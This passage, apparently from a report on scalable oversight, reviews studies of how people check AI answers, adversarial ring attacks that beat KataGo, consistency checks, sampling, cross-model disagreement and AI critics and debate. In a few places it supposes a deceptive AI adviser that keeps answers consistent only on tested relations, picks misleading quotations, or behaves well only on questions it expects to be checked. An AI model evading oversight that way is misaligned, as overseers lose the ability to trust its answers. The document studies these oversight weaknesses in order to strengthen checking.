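Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and could then change their answer. The researchers picked each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly. They also taught participants the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had reported.

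People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, they ended up getting 72 (38%) right, while tossing a coin would have got about 96 right. The overall score implies that they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right.

Some of the 72 successes involved real checking. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat after giving the wrong one earlier. Most of the remaining 12 were slips or lucky guesses.

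Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's original answer and, in an exploratory analysis, did better when that answer was wrong. But the arguments did not clearly make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reading both sides may have made people more sceptical of the model in general, which is the second of the two faults that Berger and colleagues distinguish.

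In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. They saw a written answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, which was again right 75% of the time. The researchers told them that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using AI. This resembles how people check AI in everyday life. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources.

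Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Each person did about 16 hours of research, but neither group got more answers right than if they had accepted everything GPT-4 wrote. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

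### Why research made people trust wrong answers more

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so it did provide some information. But many participants treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

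Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. If a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a person who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to about 80%, and a person who finds one should lower it to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should then fall to about 66%. More generally, people who weigh such evidence correctly won't become more confident in wrong answers on average. The participants did become more confident in them, so they must have missed contradictions or read too much into what they found.

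A wrong answer can easily produce this mistake because most of its statements may be true. A legal answer might describe five rules of evidence correctly and then apply the wrong one. Someone who looks up all five rules will confirm each of them, but the same would have happened if the conclusion had been right, so these checks provide almost no evidence about the conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. This is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. A comparison group that researched the questions first would have separated the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of law and surgery.

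Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

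People also become less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants received AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", and they gave fewer correct answers but were more confident than people without AI. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. Recchia and colleagues had found no effect from a bonus in their first experiment, but their bonus was much less direct, because people would earn it only if GPT-3.5 became more accurate by imitating their questioning. Nobody earned it.

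*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Training with human feedback can add to the problem. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that it made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only when they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system draws a path out of the maze, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out, just as a wrongly completed sudoku may still have a correct solution.

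Most explanations that researchers have tested don't show whether the answer is right. For example, a program might call a film review positive and highlight the words that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show how the program reached its verdict, but a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the verdict is right. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer.

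Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did no better than the stronger of the two alone, and in the remaining three it did equally well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Their five successes also include the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where part of the gain may have come from questions people could already answer themselves.

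They also predict that if an AI had to identify the closest of three exits, drawing the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help a person much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that no shorter path exists.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help more directly. They asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web first was right 87.7% of the time.

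People did better than the fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

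The researchers then showed separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, only one version made individual raters significantly more accurate overall. It included the search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

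When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People can simply copy a verdict, and on these sentences the verdict was wrong about 40% of the time. Quotations save people from searching but leave them to draw the conclusion. They may also help when the fact-checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from good sources. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, although a deceptive program could still choose accurate quotations that leave out the most important evidence.

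In a later round, evidence no longer improved people's judgments of the hard sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. The pool of raters had more practice by then, and accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may also explain part of Jain and colleagues' best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3% when people judged the hard sentences with evidence. The round that produced it was open to people who had taken part before, and in the later round practised raters brought overall accuracy to 90.3% without any help.

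### Reviewing an agent's steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so people have more to check than a single answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and records its actions in text and screenshots. Each of their three studies involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

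In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. The correct answer also depended partly on which ticket price was used, because prices varied by day and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price.

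For the second study, the researchers summarised the agent's work in three ways and asked whether its final answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

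People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this, because a plan can look sensible even when one of its steps contains a mistake. The list made people compare the result with what the task required, which is closer to verification. But the numbers are small, and each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

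The third study, in which the agent now ran on GPT-5, compared the ordinary record with an improved version of the list that linked to the relevant steps and websites. People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new display, people caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

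The list of requirements may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, people saw a green tick beside it. They could follow the link to check, but a row of green ticks makes checking seem unnecessary.

Looking only at the result can be even worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on the visible output of its programs. The agent never completed a full task. Many different bugs can produce the same wrong output, so people could see that something had failed but couldn't tell the agent what to fix.

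### Experts as checkers

Experts might check AI answers better because they know more about what a right answer looks like. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

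Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. It may have done so compared with the ranked list, since radiologists followed the list's first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning (30%) as when they saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). The reasoning may mainly have persuaded them to accept more correct diagnoses.

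The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. They found no significant advantage among patients for whom the advice was equally right or wrong in every group, but this analysis left out many cases where help could have made a difference. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

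Other medical studies also found little benefit for people who already knew the field. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

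These results fit an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but better than both when the people were better. The losses were mainly in making decisions, while people gained from AI when creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect. The review's findings suggest that asking a person to approve each of a superhuman system's answers may lower accuracy unless the person has a good way to verify them.

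*EduPanel* (2026) measured experts' ability to catch errors more directly. The researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of lesson videos and had teaching experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The imaginary checker in the earlier example caught 60% of errors, with the same rate of false alarms. If the AI were right 95% of the time, fewer than one in five of the experts' objections would be justified.

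Experts caught 55% of ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. If better systems make fewer obvious mistakes, their remaining errors will be more like the two-point ones, and experts may catch a smaller share of them. Jain and colleagues expect that share to become harder to measure as AI improves, because researchers will struggle to get correct answers from experts to score the checkers against.

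## Can errors be found when nobody knows the right answer?

If experts can't supply correct answers, people might rely on a system's track record instead. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, has an excellent track record. Professionals and amateurs have used it to practise and analyse games since its release in 2019, and at full strength it plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

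### Beating KataGo without playing well

The attacking program learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program assumes that its opponent will choose the moves it would choose.

The first attack led KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed because it estimated that it was far ahead. But under the computer rules it had trained on, its territory didn't count because a few stray enemy stones were still inside it. The attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, which stopped the attack completely. They then trained the attacker again.

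The second attack relied on encirclement. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker built a small group, lured KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring from the outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

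The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 passes of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million passes per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, so it wasn't beating KataGo by playing better Go.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot unconnected to the team. The bot was the strongest on its server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

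A match in July 2026 shows how unusual Pelrine's result was. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. He had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, and he planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. Pelrine had faced an older version of KataGo, but that can't explain much of the gap between receiving two stones and giving away nine.

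KataGo's record was accurate for the positions that arise when both players are trying to play well, but those positions include very few rings of stones.

### Why retraining left the weakness in place

KataGo learns by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of these training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against an updated version. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same version with more search.

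*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's continued training on ring positions. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo network, even when KataGo used 65,536 passes of search per move. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 passes per move. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, but the resulting program also lost to ring attacks.

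Wu explained the failures in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether the group inside can survive, and in many other ways, which combine into a huge number of situations. Rings seldom occur when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn these situations well. An attacker stops searching once it can win by exploiting one or two of the gaps in KataGo's play, so fixing those leaves the others open.

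Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for nothing in a position where it would normally recapture but is forbidden to by a rule against repeating earlier positions. According to Wu, the mistake is only two or three moves deep. The same shape is harmless in almost every real game, and the network's output stays the same when the rule changes. A person who knows the rule could find this error by hand, but would have to think to look for it.

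Later work has reduced the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing two designs resists the ring attacker better than a conventional one, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions training through 2025 to fix blind spots. But resistance to an old attacker is weak evidence of safety, since KataGo had beaten the old attacker before and then lost to new ones. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among Go programs' weaknesses.

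### Answers that can't all be true

The attackers proved their point by winning games. For a single recommendation there may be no such result, but people can sometimes show that two of a system's answers contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues call this a consistency check. Let x₁, x₂, … be questions, let y₁, y₂, … be their true answers, and let f(x) be the system's answer to x. A check consists of two relations, P and Q, that a person can test and for which

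if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold.

Some questions are related so that their correct answers must satisfy a certain condition. If a system's answers to those questions violate the condition, at least one answer is wrong, but this check doesn't show which.

In chess, P might be that two positions are identical except that White and Black have swapped places, and Q that the player to move has the same chances in both. Suppose a program gives that player a 70% chance in one position and 40% in the other. Nobody needs to know the true figure y to conclude that the program has made a mistake. The size of the gap also gives a minimum for the error, because

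|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ |f(x₁) − y| + |f(x₂) − y|.

The two errors add up to at least 30 percentage points, so one of them is at least 15.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with this rule and three others. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either. And playing the move the program recommends should leave its evaluation about the same, since the evaluation is supposed to assume best play.

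The researchers used 400,000 positions from a database of games for three of the rules. Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 for the fourth rule. Leela scored each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
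| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Small gaps are common, and estimates normally shift a little after a move because the game is closer to its end. Large gaps are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is about 120. One involved Leela's losing rook move, described at the start. In that case it is clear which estimate was wrong, because White can force mate. Usually a person would need a longer search or a tablebase to tell which estimate is wrong.

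More search reduced failures, but slowly. When Leela searched eight times as much, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. If the trend continued, cutting failures by 99% would take about 160 to 6,100 times as much search.

Deliberately searching for failures worked better than testing random positions. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest gaps and varies them. With Leela at 1,600 passes, 0.09% of the positions the algorithm produced had gaps above 0.75, nine times the rate in random positions. The algorithm found fewer very small gaps than random testing did, but those matter less.

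A player who steps through an engine's main line is doing the recommended-move check by hand, and may find a good move deeper in the line that the search had missed. KataGo's release notes for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental option that makes the program much more likely to take such a move into account when the player returns to the earlier position.

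### Forecasts and legal judgments

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because people have to act before the right answers exist. To be consistent, a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and checked whether each model's answers were consistent with each other. They scored inconsistencies from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, so giving each more than 60% would be a strong inconsistency. GPT-4's answers were strongly inconsistent on 10.9% of such pairs, 12.5% of questions asked in several wordings, and 16% of questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as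 the world record for the 100 metres.

The last rule concerned two events A and B. The probability that both happen can be worked out in two ways, which must agree:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

GPT-4 strongly violated this rule in 58.8% of cases, but that figure isn't comparable with the others. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 4 percentage points was enough to reach the threshold of 0.2. GPT-4's small improvement over GPT-3.5, which had a rate of 68.6%, is more concerning, because it improved much more on the other rules. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may still expose errors after models learn to pass simple ones. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

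They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, although that rise may be chance. So a developer who trains a model to pass one check can't assume that it has become consistent in general, and passing that check is weaker evidence than it was before the training.

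Later work by Paleka and colleagues scores forecasters by the guaranteed profit that their inconsistencies allow, which puts violations of different rules on one scale. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the event happens and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20, pays out one dollar whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents. If the forecaster instead gave a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the trader would sell the first ticket and buy the second. The trader would keep at least 10 cents, because a team that wins must have survived the group stage.

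Forecasts that allow a sure profit can also be improved without knowing the outcome. Forecasts are commonly graded by squaring each error and adding the squares. A forecast of 60% that an event will happen and another of 60% that it won't score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it happens or not. Changing both to 50% lowers the total to 0.50 in either case. The gain is small, and the new forecasts could still be far from the event's true probability, which might have been 95%.

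Legal judgments are harder still, since people may disagree about the right decision even when they know all the facts. They may still agree on how two cases compare. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to release 1,560 real suspects on bail, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record altered to look better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People who disagree about how strict bail should be can still agree that this is a mistake.

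In a second legal test, a program predicted whether a case involved a violation of human rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the program's verdict only when it had been close to undecided. But when the researchers reworded the fact that weighed most in the decision, half of the "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation". As in chess, a targeted search revealed the serious failures. However, rewording a fact may slightly change its meaning, in which case different answers could both be right.

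### Consistent but wrong

A system with no knowledge of its subject can pass checks like these. A chess program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four of the chess checks. A forecaster who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the checks on opposites, rewording and pairs of events, the last because both sides of the equation would be 0.5 × 0.5.

More capable systems can be consistently wrong as well. Before KataGo lost its ring, it estimated its chance of winning at 99% on move after move. Those estimates agreed until shortly before the end, so comparing them earlier in the game would not have revealed the error.

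Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could help detect lies, because they assume it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. This assumption is reasonable for a liar facing many unexpected questions. But a deceptive adviser has a reason to keep its answers consistent, and if it knows which relations people test, its answers need to satisfy only those.

Forecasts that affect what they predict pose a further difficulty. If a trusted system says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. The checks don't account for such effects. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that this matters for systems whose advice people act on, since people won't carry out a recommendation if a check makes them distrust it.

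### What a random sample can establish

People can sometimes find the right answers to a few questions by spending a lot of time or computation on them, for example by letting a chess engine search one position for a week. If they choose those questions at random, they can also use the results to estimate how often the answers they didn't check are wrong.

Suppose a share p of a system's answers is wrong. The chance that n random checks find no errors is

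(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 checks find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 checks find no errors, people can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. When n checks find no errors, this upper limit is about 3/n. If one of the 300 checks finds an error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Rare errors easily escape a sample of this size.

| Errors among all answers | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
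|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

A system that gives 1,000 recommendations a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes a mistake every ten days on average. That would be acceptable for film recommendations. But if one mistake could shut down a power grid, 300 checks that found no errors would give little assurance that the system is safe.

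These figures assume that the checkers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a share s, the limit becomes about 3/(s × n). The teaching experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors. If checkers like them found no errors in 300 checks, the limit would be about 2.3% instead of 1%. If an adviser placed its errors so that checkers caught only one in ten, the limit would be about 10%.

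Consistency checks can make up for some of this because a computer can run them in huge numbers. Leela's recommended move led to a gap above 0.5 in 0.03% of positions. A random sample of 300 positions would have had less than a 9% chance of including such a case, but the researchers tested 400,000 and found about 120.

The sample also has to resemble the cases in which people will use the system. Suppose dangerous rings occur in one in 10,000 ordinary Go games. A sample of 300 ordinary games would probably contain none. The low estimated error rate would be correct for ordinary games, but it wouldn't apply to games against Pelrine, who creates a ring every time. People should also draw the sample after the system has given its answers, and in a way that it can't predict. Otherwise the system could be careful on the questions people will check and careless or dishonest on the rest.

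### Disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing models can therefore reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. This check is most useful for errors that a model makes confidently, because the model's stated confidence gives no warning of them.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one language model's answer is to another. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text, given what comes before. The second model reads the question and the answer, and assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T to the answer's T pieces. The score is

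exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T).

If an answer has two pieces, with probabilities of 50% and 2%, the score is 10. If both probabilities were 50%, the score would be 2. In one of their examples, a model from Meta's Llama family gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family assigned "1942" a low probability, which correctly flagged an error (the year was 1941).

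They measured how often the score ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would do this half the time. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the score did it 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The score was less dependable elsewhere, and on some pairings in a trivia test the first model's own uncertainty did better.

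On the academic test, the result did not clearly depend on how much stronger the second model was than the first. The score reached 90% for one pair of same-sized models from different developers. This suggests that a different model may help even if it isn't a better one, which is encouraging for people who want to check the strongest system available. But all seven models were small, and people already knew the answers to the questions.

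Different models may still share the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that ring attacks work on KataGo and five other superhuman Go programs. If someone had asked all six about a position with a ring, they might all have been confident of winning a position that was lost. Changing the type of network didn't help, and Tseng and colleagues think a likely cause is that these programs all learn by playing against themselves.

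Agreement between models can be worth little even if they don't copy each other the way the guru's followers do. Suppose two models each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and when they agree, their answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If instead a common weakness makes both wrong on 4% of questions, and only their remaining errors are independent, their agreed answer is wrong about 4% of the time. Someone who sees only that the models usually agree can't easily tell which case applies, because models this accurate would usually agree in both.

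### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions span several fields, and no single expert can answer them. An expert may still know that one answer is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the problem isn't the heart. The paper shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from many such partial judgments.

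Each question has K possible answers, and each answer is assigned to a different expert. For every question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask only whether that expert's answer is correct. If the expert says yes, the researchers know the correct answer. If the expert says no, they can rule out that answer, and they record whether the system had chosen it.

A system that is right never chooses an option that an expert has correctly ruled out. A system that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the expert has ruled out one of those at random, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy A is therefore

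A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose each of 300 questions has four options, experts have ruled out one option on each, and the system chose the ruled-out option on 20 of them. Then q is 280/300 and the estimated accuracy is 80%, which means about 60 wrong answers. The experts have identified 20 of these, but nobody knows which answers are the other 40 or so.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more judgments. To match the precision of n ordinary correct answers, it takes

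(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

rejections. For a system with 80% accuracy, that is 3.5 times as many with four options and 11 times as many with ten. The effort may be worthwhile if nobody can supply the ordinary answers at all. Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on medical and financial questions, among others, and also used them to choose between versions of an AI agent, which improved its performance.

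The method only works if the right answer is among the options, and for a research plan or a policy it often isn't. The method also depends heavily on experts not rejecting right answers. Suppose the researchers ask about 1,000 questions with four options, and the system is right on 80%. The expert they pick will be responsible for the right answer about 250 times. If experts wrongly reject it in a tenth of those cases, the estimated accuracy falls from 80% to about 73%, because the system loses credit for correct answers. Such rejections become more likely as a system's best answers look wrong to experts more often. For example, the grandmaster who took the pawn would probably have ruled out AlphaZero's queen retreat.

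## Can AI critics and debates bring a long check within human reach?

To reject an answer, an expert first has to notice what is wrong with it. A critic, an AI system that looks for faults in answers, might do this for them. Once a critic points out the one faulty line in a long program, a programmer who would never have found it may need only a few minutes to confirm the fault.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write critiques and showed them to people reviewing summaries. The reviewers took only slightly longer and reported more flaws of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. Most of the flaws they reported drew on the model's critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they used. They also rated the summaries lower, but that doesn't show that their ratings became more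 accurate, because people who read a list of complaints may mark down a good summary too.

Two years later OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and that the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead people into making mistakes. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and invented fewer.

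Invented faults are a bigger problem when most answers are right. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Over 1,000 answers, the critic raises 40 justified objections and 190 unjustified ones. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each unjustified objection, dismissing them all takes about 16 hours. This may still be much quicker than searching all 1,000 answers for faults unaided, but it works only if the person can tell real faults from invented ones.

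By 2026, AI critics could help weaker checkers with hard problems, though not reliably. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and argue for its solutions. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each solution. A weaker model, which could see the full problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%.

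In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Judges in those pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less for itself after reading the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it checks solutions better than the judge does and the judge tests the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and none of the judges was human.

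### One path through the tree

A person may be unable to tell whether a critic's objection is sound. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting another AI system point out flaws in the objection, then letting the critic reply, and so on. In the proposed debate, two systems called Alice and Bob answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win.

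In chess, Alice might claim that White can force a win within ten half-moves. She plays White and Bob plays Black. The judge only has to check whether their single line of play ends in checkmate, while a person checking the claim alone would face about 52.5 million lines. If the claim is true, Alice has a good answer to every reply, so she wins whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can always find a reply that avoids the loss. With perfect players, the result of this one line therefore shows whether the claim is true.

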